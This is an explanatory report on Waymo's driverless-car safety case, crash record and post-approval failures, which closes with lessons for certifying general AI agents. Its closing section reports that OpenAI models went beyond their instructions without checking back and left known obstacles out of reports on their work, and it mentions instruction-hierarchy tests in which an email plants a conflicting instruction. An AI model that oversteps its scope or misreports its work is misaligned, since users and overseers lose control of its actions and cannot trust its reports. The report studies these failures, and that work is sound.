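Waymo writes its safety case as tables in ordinary language. For each testing method, Waymo claims to have a suitable criterion, and supports this with the subclaims that the criterion is reasonable and that credible evidence shows the automated driving system meets it. The tables also have columns for limitations and alternatives that Waymo rejected. Waymo added these columns because critics such as the safety engineer Nancy Leveson have warned that people writing a safety case tend to look for evidence that confirms it.

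A fragment about fire engines, with invented content, might look like this:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | The car makes way for fire engines without unreasonable delay. |
| Subclaim 1 | Clearing the path within 10 seconds in 95% of encounters is a reasonable criterion. |
| Argument | Attentive drivers in the same city usually need about 10 seconds. |
| Subclaim 2 | The car meets the criterion. |
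| Evidence | It cleared the path in time in 291 of 300 simulated encounters, or 97%. |
| Limitation | In every encounter, the car had free space that it could legally enter. |
| Rejected alternative | Stopping at once in the lane, which would block narrow streets. |

The first subclaim is a normative judgment, and a fire chief might not accept that one fire engine in 20 should wait longer than 10 seconds. An engineer can check the second by rerunning the simulations. The limitation also matters because it excludes the rule conflict that arises when the only free space is beyond a solid line. The claim covers all encounters, so the evidence doesn't fully support it, even though 97 percent exceeds the 95 percent threshold.

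### What Waymo has and hasn't published

Favarò and colleagues describe how Waymo builds its safety case but don't publish the case itself. They divide hazards into three groups. Architectural hazards come from the design of the vehicle and its sensors, such as a blind spot. Behavioral hazards come from how the automated driving system (ADS) drives, such as getting too close to other road users. Operational hazards come from running the service, such as a stranger getting into a car.

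For driving behavior, Waymo sorts its evidence along five dimensions:

- how severe the harm could be;
- whether the ADS started the conflict or responded to somebody else's surprising action;
- whether the evidence concerns obeying the law, avoiding conflicts or avoiding collisions;
- whether the system was working normally or had a fault;
- whether the evidence concerns single events or overall rates.

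This scheme accounts for cases in which a car breaks the law without endangering anyone. It also guards against relying only on overall rates, which the researchers acknowledge can miss some forms of risk.

The people who write the safety case are separate from those who run the tests. Waymo's specialists check the text, and another internal reviewer looks for bias. The arrangement is sensible, but all of these people answer to the company that wants to release the software. Favarò and colleagues also caution that a well-made argument doesn't imply a good automated driving system.

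### Twelve criteria for releasing software

*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle et al., 2025) lists the twelve criteria Waymo uses to review a new release. Six concern engineering and management: system safety, cybersecurity, verification of requirements, handling of software bugs, risk management, and monitoring in the field. The other six concern driving more directly: collision avoidance, predicted collision rates, stops and delays, traffic rules, interactions with vulnerable road users (pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists), and situations that could cause severe injuries.

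The specialist in charge of each method proposes targets and reports the results. A committee of senior leaders makes a recommendation, and Waymo's Safety Board decides. The board can approve a release with limits, such as a cap on the fleet's mileage, a small number of cars at first, or fewer miles in one city than in another.

None of the twelve criteria automatically overrides the others. A single event has blocked a release, but one failed indicator seldom decides the outcome. *Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems*, a 2020 proposal, is stricter. Under it, an ADS fails if it breaks any prescriptive rule, and testers weigh its risks only if it breaks none. Waymo's approach can allow a justified violation, such as crossing a line to avoid a child. But outsiders can't tell whether the board has let a good collision score make up for a poor record on traffic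 law.

The nearest criteria for three kinds of conduct are as follows.

| Conduct | Nearest criterion | What Waymo assesses |
|---|---|---|
| Obeying traffic law | Compliance with the rules of the road | Scores in groups of scenarios, and rates per mile or per encounter |
| Obeying officers and making way for ambulances | None by name; partly traffic rules and delays | As above, plus how long the car holds up other vehicles |
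| Driving lawfully but inconsiderately | None by name; partly interactions with vulnerable road users | A qualitative review of notable events |

The 2025 paper gives no numerical targets or results for any of them, and argues that industry and regulators should first agree on which measures to use.

Waymo identifies the traffic rules that apply, interprets them and turns them into requirements it can test. It must either decide at this stage what happens when two rules conflict or leave that to the software. The published criterion doesn't explain how such conflicts are resolved. Waymo sets target rates only for "prioritized" kinds of compliance, which it doesn't list.

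The criterion on delays measures how long a car obstructs traffic, relative to how much the fleet drives. It would cover a long wait behind a broken-down van, which most of the approval rules examined so far could miss. But the published description doesn't distinguish between delaying an ambulance and delaying a delivery van.

Waymo calls predictable, courteous driving "drivership". Kusano (2023), in *Comparison of Waymo RO Crash Data*, describes it as being a good citizen of the road, which covers more than crash risk. Drivership isn't one of the twelve criteria, though Waymo's reviewers also consider measures outside the formal list. They might therefore look into a car that regularly frightens cyclists without hitting them, but no published threshold would stop its release.

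### Tests against an attentive driver

Waymo has published far more detail about its collision tests. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) compares the ADS with a model driver called NIEON, short for "non-impaired, eyes on conflict", who is sober and always watching the developing danger. No real driver can be that attentive all the time.

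The researchers fitted NIEON's response times to recordings of human drivers who had their eyes on the road. The model responds faster when a danger develops quickly. Unlike the simplest UN model driver, which can only brake, NIEON can also swerve left or right. The researchers simulate all three maneuvers and count the best result, which gives NIEON an advantage over a real driver, who has to choose one in an instant.

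Before its driverless service began in San Francisco and central Phoenix, Waymo ran more than 13,000 simulated scenarios. Of these, 48% involved pedestrians or cyclists, and the rest involved other vehicles. Most simulations used sensor data that Waymo had recorded on a test track. To check the simulator, Waymo also ran about 70 scenarios on a track, using soft mannequins that the car could hit safely.

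The researchers divided the scenarios into 35 groups by type of conflict. In each group, the ADS had to have no more collisions than NIEON and no more crashes likely to cause serious injury. It also had to meet both conditions for vehicles as a whole and for pedestrians and cyclists as a whole, and it met all of these requirements. Grouping the results prevents good performance in common situations from hiding poor performance with, say, pedestrians who step out from behind trucks.

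These tests still contain value judgments. A crash between vehicles counts as serious if the estimated chance of a serious injury is at least 5%. The threshold is 10% for adult pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, and 1.5% for child pedestrians. A 7% risk would therefore count as serious for someone in a car but not for an adult on a bicycle. However, Waymo uses a model driver that reacts faster in the scenarios with pedestrians and cyclists, which makes that comparison stricter.

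In a group of scenarios with pedestrians crossing, a new software release had more simulated collisions than the previous one. The older release had braked lightly and passed close to the pedestrian, while the new one braked earlier and harder. Waymo considered the new behavior more cautious and accepted it, since the ADS still met the criterion. That was probably the right decision, but the collision count alone would have favored the older release's less courteous driving.

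The tests cover only dangers that other road users create. For example, they don't estimate the risk to people in the next lane if the ADS swerves into it. Their coverage also depends on the list of scenarios. When the team reviewed 419 simulated collisions based on events from road testing, it found that the list had missed 106 of them, or 25%. Of those, 46 involved vehicles leaving parking spaces or driveways in unfamiliar ways. Adding the missing scenarios improved later tests, but the omissions show how much even an experienced developer can fail to foresee.

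### The record over 271 million miles

Waymo's online safety hub covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Its cars were in 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers. Human drivers would have had about 1,023 such crashes over that distance, while Waymo had about 182, or 82% fewer. Waymo also expressed this result as 841 crashes avoided, the first time it had given such a number, according to *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* (Loupia, 2026).

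Crashes causing serious injury or death were 95% less frequent. Injury crashes were down 93% for pedestrians, 86% for cyclists and 82% for motorcyclists. Waymo hasn't driven enough miles for a reliable comparison of deaths alone.

The human crash rate comes from police crash records and estimates of how far people drive in the same areas. Waymo includes only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways. It gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, because busy districts have more crashes per mile.

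It also corrects for an estimated 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police, which raises the human rate considerably. Without the correction, the human rate would be about 2.56 and Waymo's would still be 74% lower.

The comparison also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo car, a choice that matters more for assessing judgment. It does so because police records don't count untouched vehicles either, which keeps the comparison fair to both sides. But if a cyclist swerved to avoid a robotaxi and fell without touching it, the injury wouldn't be counted.

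The smallest improvement in injury crashes is for rear-end crashes. Waymo's cars were in 88 of these, compared with an expected 169. The count includes crashes regardless of fault, so it doesn't show how often another driver hit a Waymo car from behind, or how often the Waymo car had stopped unnecessarily.

### What outside researchers found

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American insurers, published its own comparison in July 2026. Over about 50 million miles, it found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, making Waymo's rate 68% lower, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Waymo lists a statement by the institute's chief research officer under its research partners, so the two organizations have some connection, but the institute produced a separate estimate.

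ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) gives the IIHS study's results by city, which differ from Waymo's in one important respect.

| City | Waymo's injury crashes per million miles | Waymo's human benchmark | Reduction, according to Waymo | Reduction in crashes, according to IIHS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% | 76% |
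| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% | 71% |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% | 35% |

Waymo's figures show a larger reduction in crashes in San Francisco than in any other city, while the institute's show the smallest reduction there. The studies cover different amounts of driving, and Waymo's figures here include only crashes with injuries, so they could both be right. But Waymo's benchmark for San Francisco is more than three times its benchmark for Phoenix, and the 90% reduction there depends heavily on the San Francisco benchmark. Both studies still find fewer crashes than human drivers would have had.

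Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, is more skeptical and points out that crash data are much harder to sort through for driverless cars than for human drivers. According to Quartz (2026), other analysts note that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. This limits how far the results apply elsewhere but doesn't weaken them much for the streets where the cars operate.

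As a separate check, the reinsurer Swiss Re worked with Waymo to study insurance claims from 25 million miles of Waymo driving. They found 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for bodily injury than for human drivers overall. The reductions were still 86% and 90% when compared with drivers of recent car models, so newer safety equipment, such as brakes and warning systems, can't explain most of the difference.

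### Why not rely on the crash record?

The best argument for relying on the crash record is that bad judgment should eventually hurt someone. Suppose again that officers wave cars across a solid line once every 100,000 miles, and that Waymo's cars have therefore met this situation about 2,700 times. If one in 20 of those encounters had caused an injury, there would have been about 136 injury crashes. That many would be hard to miss in a total of 182, so however the cars handle the situation, they can't be injuring people that often.

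A second argument is that human drivers face no stricter test. It would be odd to keep a car off the road for failing a test that most people never take, particularly if the delay led to hundreds more injuries.

The first argument is strong for misjudgments that often cause crashes, but much weaker for those that rarely do. If only one in 1,000 of those encounters caused an injury, the expected total would be about three, too few to notice among the 182. A car that ignores an officer and drives slowly down a closed street may injure nobody, and one that delays an ambulance may contribute to a patient's death without being in a crash.

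Waymo's figures show large improvements for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, but these averages could also hide a higher risk for smaller groups. Human drivers would have had about 93 injury crashes with pedestrians over the same distance, and Waymo had seven. If wheelchair users were normally involved in 1% of such crashes, they would be in about one of the 93. If they were in two of Waymo's seven, that would suggest their risk had doubled, even though pedestrian crashes as a whole had fallen by 93%. But two crashes could be chance, so testing directly how the car responds to wheelchairs would be much more informative.

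Waymo's crash record also combines results from many past software releases, and a new release could introduce a new fault. Suppose the fleet drives four million miles a week. At the current rate it would have about three injury crashes, and a release that doubled the rate would cause about five. Even at the current rate, about one week in seven would have at least five by chance, so Waymo couldn't be confident from one week's crashes that the rate had changed.

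Waymo uses its release criteria and safety case to decide what is safe enough, and later uses the crash record to check whether they worked. It doesn't claim that the crash comparison establishes that threshold.

### The duty to take care

The comparison with human drivers also leaves out that people remain liable for how they drive after they pass the driving test. A driver who runs a red light and injures a pedestrian can't escape liability by pointing to 30 years without a crash. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who helped write UL 4600, and William Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, have argued that an ADS should owe other people the same duty of care as a human driver. Their 2023 paper, *A Reasonable Driver Standard for Automated Vehicle Safety*, proposes treating an ADS as negligent whenever it causes a crash and an attentive, unimpaired human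 driver would have avoided the harm, even if the fleet has a good average safety record.

Koopman and Widen's attentive driver resembles Waymo's NIEON model, but Waymo requires its ADS to do at least as well as the model across a group of scenarios. Kusano and colleagues consider it impractical to beat the model in every variation, partly because NIEON is credited with the best of three maneuvers. Under Koopman and Widen's proposal, each injured person could have their own case examined, and good performance across the group wouldn't settle it.

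Favarò and colleagues, who cite a different paper by Koopman and Widen, reply that a developer needs both acceptable overall rates and acceptable behavior in single events, and shouldn't have to choose between them. This is reasonable, and Waymo's twelve criteria include both. But Waymo sets the targets itself and doesn't publish them, so an injured cyclist can't find out what standard the car had to meet.

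A fleet might drive negligently a few times a year and still prevent hundreds of injuries, so taking it off the road for that negligence would be a mistake. The duty of care allows the service to continue and can make the manufacturer compensate the people its cars injure, much as a careful surgeon remains liable for a careless operation.

The duty of care has a gap too. A negligence claim normally requires someone to have suffered harm, so nobody can normally sue when a car ignores an officer but harms nobody. For the delayed ambulance, the patient's family would have to prove that the delay made a difference. The approval rules don't fully close this gap. The 2025 paper *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving Regulation* concludes that UN Regulation No. 157 and the EU's 2022 regulation leave it unclear how developers can deal in practice with aspects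 of safety beyond net accident statistics.

Waymo already collects some of the missing information. Its criteria include success rates per encounter with certain traffic rules and measurements of how long its cars delay others. It could publish these every quarter alongside the crash figures, with separate totals for officers' directions and emergency vehicles. Counting the encounters accurately would be difficult, because a car that fails to recognize an officer won't log the encounter. Somebody would have to watch a random sample of the video or compare the company's logs with police and fire department records.

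## School buses, police officers and closed roads: Waymo's failures after approval

Between September 2025 and November 2026, Waymo's driverless cars repeatedly passed stopped school buses and drove into closed freeway lanes. One also had a collision after something briefly hid the officer directing it. All of these cars already had permission to drive. Nearly all the incidents ended without a collision, so they barely affect Waymo's low crash rate.

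A car that makes a mistake like this may have failed to detect something, lacked the relevant rule, misread an instruction or ranked its goals wrongly. These faults can look the same from outside, but they need different fixes and different tests to catch them.

### Why cars that had stopped for a school bus drove on

Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus showing its stop signals and to remain stopped. NHTSA began investigating Waymo in October 2025 after video from Atlanta, Georgia, showed one of its cars driving around a bus while children were getting off. NHTSA said the car passed close to the children at the front of the bus and then passed the stop arm on the bus's left side. Because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, the agency thought similar incidents had very likely already happened.

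The school district in Austin, Texas, knew of 20 incidents of Waymo cars passing stopped school buses by early January, according to Campus Safety's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses* (2026), and the district reported at least two more that month. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports six in Atlanta's public schools. That makes at least 28 from two school systems. In one Austin case, a car passed a bus moments after a student crossed in front of the bus, while the student was still in the road (The Robot Report).

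Waymo explained the cause in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The company designs its cars not to hold up priority vehicles, including public and school buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. After that, a car that had stopped for a school bus, or was about to, sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way. It then drove on to clear the path while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out.

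In these cases the car had detected the bus and determined that it had to stop, but it wrongly predicted that the bus was waiting for the car, when the bus was waiting for children. This error would have done no harm if the software had ranked staying stopped for a stop arm above making way for a bus, and Waymo's repair corrected that ranking. The feature for making way was older than the August release, so the wrong ranking may have been in the software for some time, causing no trouble until the new predictions brought the two aims into conflict.

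No authority had to examine the August release before Waymo installed it, and even California wouldn't have required a new permit, so the check fell to Waymo's own release review. A test that ended once the car had stopped for the bus would have missed the fault. A better test would keep the stop arm out for a minute or two, place the car where it might seem to block the bus, and fail the car if it moved before the arm folded in. Waymo hasn't said publicly whether it ran such a test.

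Waymo found the fault through monitoring on the road. Its staff picked up the first known event on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then continued. Nobody had issued a citation for it. In October, engineers looking into a rise in such events identified the cause, and Waymo installed the repair on every affected car between 5 and 17 November. It filed the recall, covering 3,067 systems, on 10 December. In the eight weeks between the first known event and the last repair, police or school authorities issued 12 citations for the same behavior.

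### A wrong answer from Michigan

On 12 January 2026, eight weeks after Waymo had finished the repair, one of its cars passed another school bus in Austin. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the federal accident investigators, the empty car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then sent a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. The ranking of aims does not seem to have been the problem this time.

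The car had sent the right question to a human assistant, who gave the wrong answer. Investigators have not yet explained why. The video may have been poor, or the assistant may have misread it or answered too quickly. It is also unclear whether the software had detected the stop arms itself. If it had, its developers had let a human's answer override its sensors, which is a questionable choice when a mistake could injure a child. If it hadn't, requesting help was sensible, and the software had little evidence against the reply.

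An approval authority could have tested for this weakness by showing each remote assistant recordings of fifty school buses, some loading children and some parked, and counting the errors. If assistants answered 99% of questions about buses correctly and received 1,000 a month (both figures are invented), they would still give ten wrong answers a month. California's training rules for remote staff set no maximum error rate.

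Five human drivers passed the same bus. Waymo's Safety Board also considered how often people do this when it decided on the December recall. Comparing the cars with human drivers helps estimate how much danger the cars add to a street, but it is a poor guide to how the cars should drive, because none of those five drivers was behaving like the competent and careful driver described in the UN and British rules.

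### The federal investigations in November 2026

NHTSA closed its first investigation on 6 November 2026 and opened a recall query, covering 2,895 vehicles, to examine whether an earlier recall had fixed the problem. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo finished installing the repair. The agency treats the total as confidential (Bot Mutiny, *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the*, 2026), so outsiders can't tell how large that majority is.

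A recall query can lead NHTSA to demand a new or wider recall, but it isn't a finding that the repair failed. The NTSB is still investigating the Austin incidents and intends to issue safety recommendations. Both agencies are separately investigating a January crash in which a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, California. Nothing published connects the crash with the school-bus fault.

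### Into closed freeway lanes

Waymo's trouble with roadworks began months before California acted. The table combines Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) with the autumn figures from *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026).

| Date (2026) | Events | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | 6 | In Phoenix, cars drove past signs closing a ramp and into planned construction zones |
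| 18 May | 7 | In the San Francisco Bay Area, cars drove between cones into lanes with active construction |
| 1 October to 6 November | 8 | Cars entered closed lanes |
| 9 November | 3 | Cars entered closed lanes |

In Phoenix the cars didn't recognize the signs, so they failed either to detect them or to interpret them correctly. Waymo's explanation for May is less definite, saying that the cars had wrongly prioritized avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" had failed to recognize the construction zone. If there were debris in a car's lane and a row of cones closing the next one, the car would steer between the cones if it didn't recognize the closure, or if it did but ranked the debris as the greater danger. Distinguishing these faults requires the logs, and the seven cars may not all have had the same one.

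Waymo's repair in June addressed both possibilities. It improved recognition of construction zones, gave them more weight relative to other hazards, and made cars slow down when they might be in one. The company also began using more information about planned closures and gave remote assistants more ways to help. Waymo says it started returning to freeways on 25 June, though *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) puts the return in late July. Either way, the cars were entering closed lanes again by October. Waymo has attributed the new events only to "unusual circumstances", so outsiders can't tell which part of the repair fell short, or whether the cars met something new.

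A staged test could have caught much of this before approval. An examiner could close a lane on a test track at night with standard signs and cones, put an obstacle in the open lane, and see whether the car stays out of the closed one. Almost everybody agrees on the right result if the car has room to stop, so the test would be nearly as easy to score as a cut-in test. California's test miles don't guarantee that a car will encounter this situation.

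### The car that tried to pass the highway patrol

On 6 November, California Highway Patrol cars were running a traffic break on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. In a traffic break, officers drive ahead of traffic to slow it down, often weaving across the lanes. A Waymo car tried to get past and briefly drove onto the shoulder, Rivers reports. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* describes video of an officer swerving in front of the car to slow it down.

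This failure is harder to diagnose. There may have been no sign, cone or hand signal to read, because in a traffic break officers direct drivers through the movement of their patrol cars. The Waymo may have failed to identify the cars as police. It may have identified them but treated their weaving as erratic driving to get away from. Or it may have registered that officers were holding traffic back and still prioritized making progress over waiting. Waymo hasn't published a cause, and the video isn't enough to determine it.

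An approval test for police instructions would probably have used an officer on foot with a raised hand, and a car could pass that test and still fail to recognize a moving roadblock. The safety case has an advantage over a fixed list of tests here, provided that someone shows it to the highway patrol, because officers who regularly run moving roadblocks would probably notice that the document left them out. In this case, a video on social media brought the problem to public attention.

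### California's "imminent hazard" finding

On 11 November the state's DMV barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless vehicles on any California freeway, in an order that became public on 17 November. Jonathan Groveman, a DMV spokesperson, said the freeway operations posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because cars had repeatedly entered active construction zones with workers and equipment present, according to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). He told KQED, in *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, that the traffic break also contributed to the order, and that the incidents came after earlier restrictions and corrective actions in response to the 18 May incidents.

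Waymo replied that there were no injuries or collisions when three of its cars entered a closure on U.S. 101 on 5 November. It also suspended driverless freeway trips in its other markets, Phoenix, Miami and Austin, while it evaluated its performance. The cars still give more than half a million rides a week on ordinary streets, and Waymo is still testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel.

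Potter quotes the company calling the episodes "largely isolated incidents". They are rare relative to all those rides, but 11 entries into closed lanes in 40 days, after a recall meant to prevent them, are hard to call isolated. The DMV was right not to wait for a crash, because a road worker hit at freeway speed would probably die. It used a limited restriction, which its new permit rules allow, and left the street service running.

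Before the cars can return, Waymo must provide evidence that they can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations within their operational design domain (ODD). The department will review the evidence and decide, but it has not announced a timetable or a pass mark, such as a number of closures the cars must handle without a mistake. Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles because of the problem with closed lanes. It had no final repair by the end of November, so for now the remedy is to keep them off freeways.

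### When a passing obstruction hides the officer

Waymo filed another recall on the same day, 19 November, over intersections where an officer directs traffic by hand. 界面's *Waymo在美召回4488辆自动驾驶汽车* (2026), a Chinese news report on NHTSA's notice, says that a car that had stopped for an officer's hand signal might not stay stopped and could enter the intersection without permission. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the recall followed a collision in which a Waymo had obeyed an officer until something temporarily obstructed the officer. Waymo had finished updating its cars by 6 November.

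The car had recognized the officer and correctly interpreted the signal, which is the part of the task that most people would think to test. But it apparently misjudged how long the instruction lasted. A human driver assumes that an officer who disappears behind a truck is still there and still wants traffic to wait. The published accounts fit two explanations. The software may have lost track of the officer, which would be a fault in perception, or it may have been built to treat a stop signal as over once it was no longer visible, which would be a misreading of what officers mean.

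A year earlier, Waymo's cars had shown a similar weakness around school buses. In both cases the car stopped correctly but left too soon. The EU's test of whether a car obeys an officer's order to stop might miss this fault if the officer stays in plain view and the test ends once the car has stopped. Testers could easily drive a van between the officer and the car for five seconds to check for it. Here the fault came to light through a collision, which approval is supposed to prevent.

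Public evidence on emergency scenes is more limited. NHTSA's brief descriptions of cars blocking ambulances don't establish why the cars did so. A car may have failed to detect the siren, or detected it and found no legal place to go. The published count of Waymo's stops during the San Francisco blackout doesn't separate them by cause either.

### What officers expect of a driverless car

Researchers at the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute asked 79 police officers, firefighters and emergency medical staff from 22 US states and three Canadian provinces how they would deal with a car that has no driver. Terry, Trimble and colleagues (2021), in *In Pursuit of Emergency Procedures for Automated Driving System-Involved Scenarios*, used focus groups and interviews. They covered six situations:

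- responding to an incident;
- securing a scene;
- directing traffic;
- traffic stops and checkpoints;
- abandoned vehicles;
- stabilizing a vehicle and getting people out of it.

For each one, participants described how they approach an ordinary car and what they would have to change for a driverless one. Most of the responses (59) concerned needing to know how to disable the vehicle. Participants also saw possible benefits, including fewer traffic stops, safer traffic control and more information on the way to a scene. The study was exploratory and took place before most officers had encountered a robotaxi, so it is better evidence of what worried them than of how the cars behave.

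Their main demand was for control, and good judgment by the car was at most a secondary one. That is understandable, because an officer at a crash has no time to find out whether a car has interpreted instructions correctly, while an authority can easily check an off switch. But an off switch only helps an officer who can reach the car or its operator. It would not have helped the officer at the intersection, who had every reason to think the car was following instructions.

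The same institute later published a white paper with the International Association of Chiefs of Police and the US Justice Department's community policing office, drawing on a survey of 378 police and first responders. As the COPS Office (2025) summarizes it, first responders need to recognize a driverless vehicle at once, know how to signal it to stop, and make sure it stays stopped. That last point anticipated Waymo's recall by more than a year. Participants also doubted that cars would identify an officer in the road and follow the officer's directions.

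One officer suggested that directing traffic might eventually require standard equipment and motions that the cars can recognize. Standard gestures would make testing much simpler because examiners and developers would work from the same list. They would also shift part of the work from the companies to the police, who would have to remember the approved gestures during an emergency. The cars would still need to stop for an officer who didn't have the right equipment.

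### Does one repair teach the whole fleet?

A good defence of this record is that Waymo can correct a mistake in every car it owns, which took it only 12 days in November 2025. A ticket for passing a school bus teaches only the driver who gets it, so the five people who drove past the bus on 12 January would each have to learn separately. On this view, some failures after approval are acceptable in exchange for a system that never has to repeat a mistake.

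The school-bus record supports only part of this. Updates spread faults as efficiently as repairs, and an update in September spread this one across the fleet. The repair also covered only the cause that engineers had found, the incorrect ranking of two aims. A remote assistant's wrong answer then produced the same dangerous result. Five of the incidents in Austin happened after Waymo had assured the district that new software would solve the problem, according to The Robot Report.

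NHTSA's finding that most incidents came after the repair doesn't show whether the repair made them less frequent. The real figures are confidential, but as an invented example, suppose there were 40 incidents in the eight weeks before the repair was complete and 60 in the year after it. Most would have come after the repair, even though the weekly rate had fallen from five to just over one. Cutting the rate by about three quarters would be a real improvement, but the repair wouldn't have eliminated the problem.

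Waymo says it has had no citations over school buses since March 2026. If that is right, the cars probably did improve, about four months later than the company first believed. But a citation requires somebody to notice the violation and act on it, and schools were closed for part of that time. Waymo could make a much stronger case by publishing how many stopped buses its cars meet each month and how many they pass illegally. By the arithmetic used for California's test miles, 3,000 consecutive encounters without a violation would put the plausible failure rate below about one in 1,000.

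A driverless fleet also puts people at risk while its faults are being fixed. Austin's school district asked Waymo to stop driving at the times when buses were picking up and dropping off children, and Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, asked the company whether it would. Waymo refused because it believed its software fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The company had some grounds for refusing, since some of its passengers would have gone by human-driven car instead, and human drivers crash more often and pass school buses too. But it could have kept its cars off streets with bus stops for an hour or two each school day until independent counts showed that the fix worked. No American approval rule required it to do so, and its cars passed two more buses in the second week of January.

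## What car approval suggests for certifying general AI agents

General AI agents reach the public with less outside examination than driverless cars do. In the United States and the EU, no authority has to approve an agent before people can use it, even if it can send emails, spend money and change a company's records. Developers test their own models, let some outsiders test them, and follow laws that mainly concern rare, severe harm.

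### How an agent gets released today

OpenAI decides on releases much as Waymo does. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, a group of company leaders recommends safeguards for a new model, senior management approves or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees these decisions. If a model's capabilities reach a "High" threshold, OpenAI may not deploy it until the company has sufficiently reduced the severe risks, but the company itself decides what counts as sufficient. In 2025 it also reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards (Fortune, 2025), whereas a carmaker can't loosen the UN's cut-in threshold because a competitor's cars are less safe.

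The process can stop a release, though. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had not met the standard for "scope and authorization" or for how it reported its work to users, according to Sunil's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety concerns* (2026). Kanchwala's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (2026) reports that it did worse than its predecessor on both. Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026) adds that the model would go beyond its instructions without checking back.

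Jain described a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding "laziness" when a task runs into difficulty. The same trade-off arises for driverless cars at the broken-down van, where one car might cross the solid line too readily and another might wait too long. Jain didn't say how much of either fault would be acceptable, so outsiders can't tell how far the model fell short.

Kate Devlin, a professor at King's College London, took the decision as a reminder that companies, not regulators, still decide what is safe. OpenAI's later release of GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, supports this view. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays the company's own account that the model performed about as well as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. OpenAI may have had good reasons to accept this, but it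 didn't have to persuade an authority.

Outside testers can get problems fixed before release. SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, received access 22 days before launch, according to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). With one layer of safeguards switched off, an early variant rarely refused requests for help in evading biosecurity screening. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied a variant that refused every such request. A good vehicle inspector does something similar, but these tests covered biological misuse, not whose instructions an agent should follow.

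The EU AI Act also requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework in May explaining how its practices align with the Act's code of practice and with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act. Illinois will require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster. An auditor can check whether a developer follows its safety framework, but that framework may not cover an agent that books the wrong flight because it followed instructions from someone it shouldn't have.

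*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes four arguments a developer could make in a safety case for an AI model: that the system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that controls would prevent one, that the system is trustworthy even though it could cause one, or that credible AI advisers consider it safe. The argument from trustworthiness comes closest to a claim about judgment. Waymo can support its safety case with millions of miles of driving in the cities where it operates, but a developer of general agents has to use test results to argue that an agent will be safe on tasks nobody has listed.

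### Whose instructions count

Several tests already examine what a model does when instructions conflict. In these tests, system instructions from the developer or the business deploying the agent usually rank first, followed by the user's instructions and then anything the agent reads while working, such as a web page or an email.

*Language Shapes Instruction Hierarchy Compliance in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) introduces a test of this kind with 78,894 cases in six languages. In half the conditions, the model receives only the higher-ranking instruction, and in the other half, a lower-ranking instruction contradicts it. If the model succeeds without the conflict and fails with it, the conflict probably caused the failure. An examiner watching a car sit behind a van cannot make this comparison. In one case from *IH-Benchmark* (2026), a user asks for their latest emails, and one email contains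 an instruction that conflicts with the user's.

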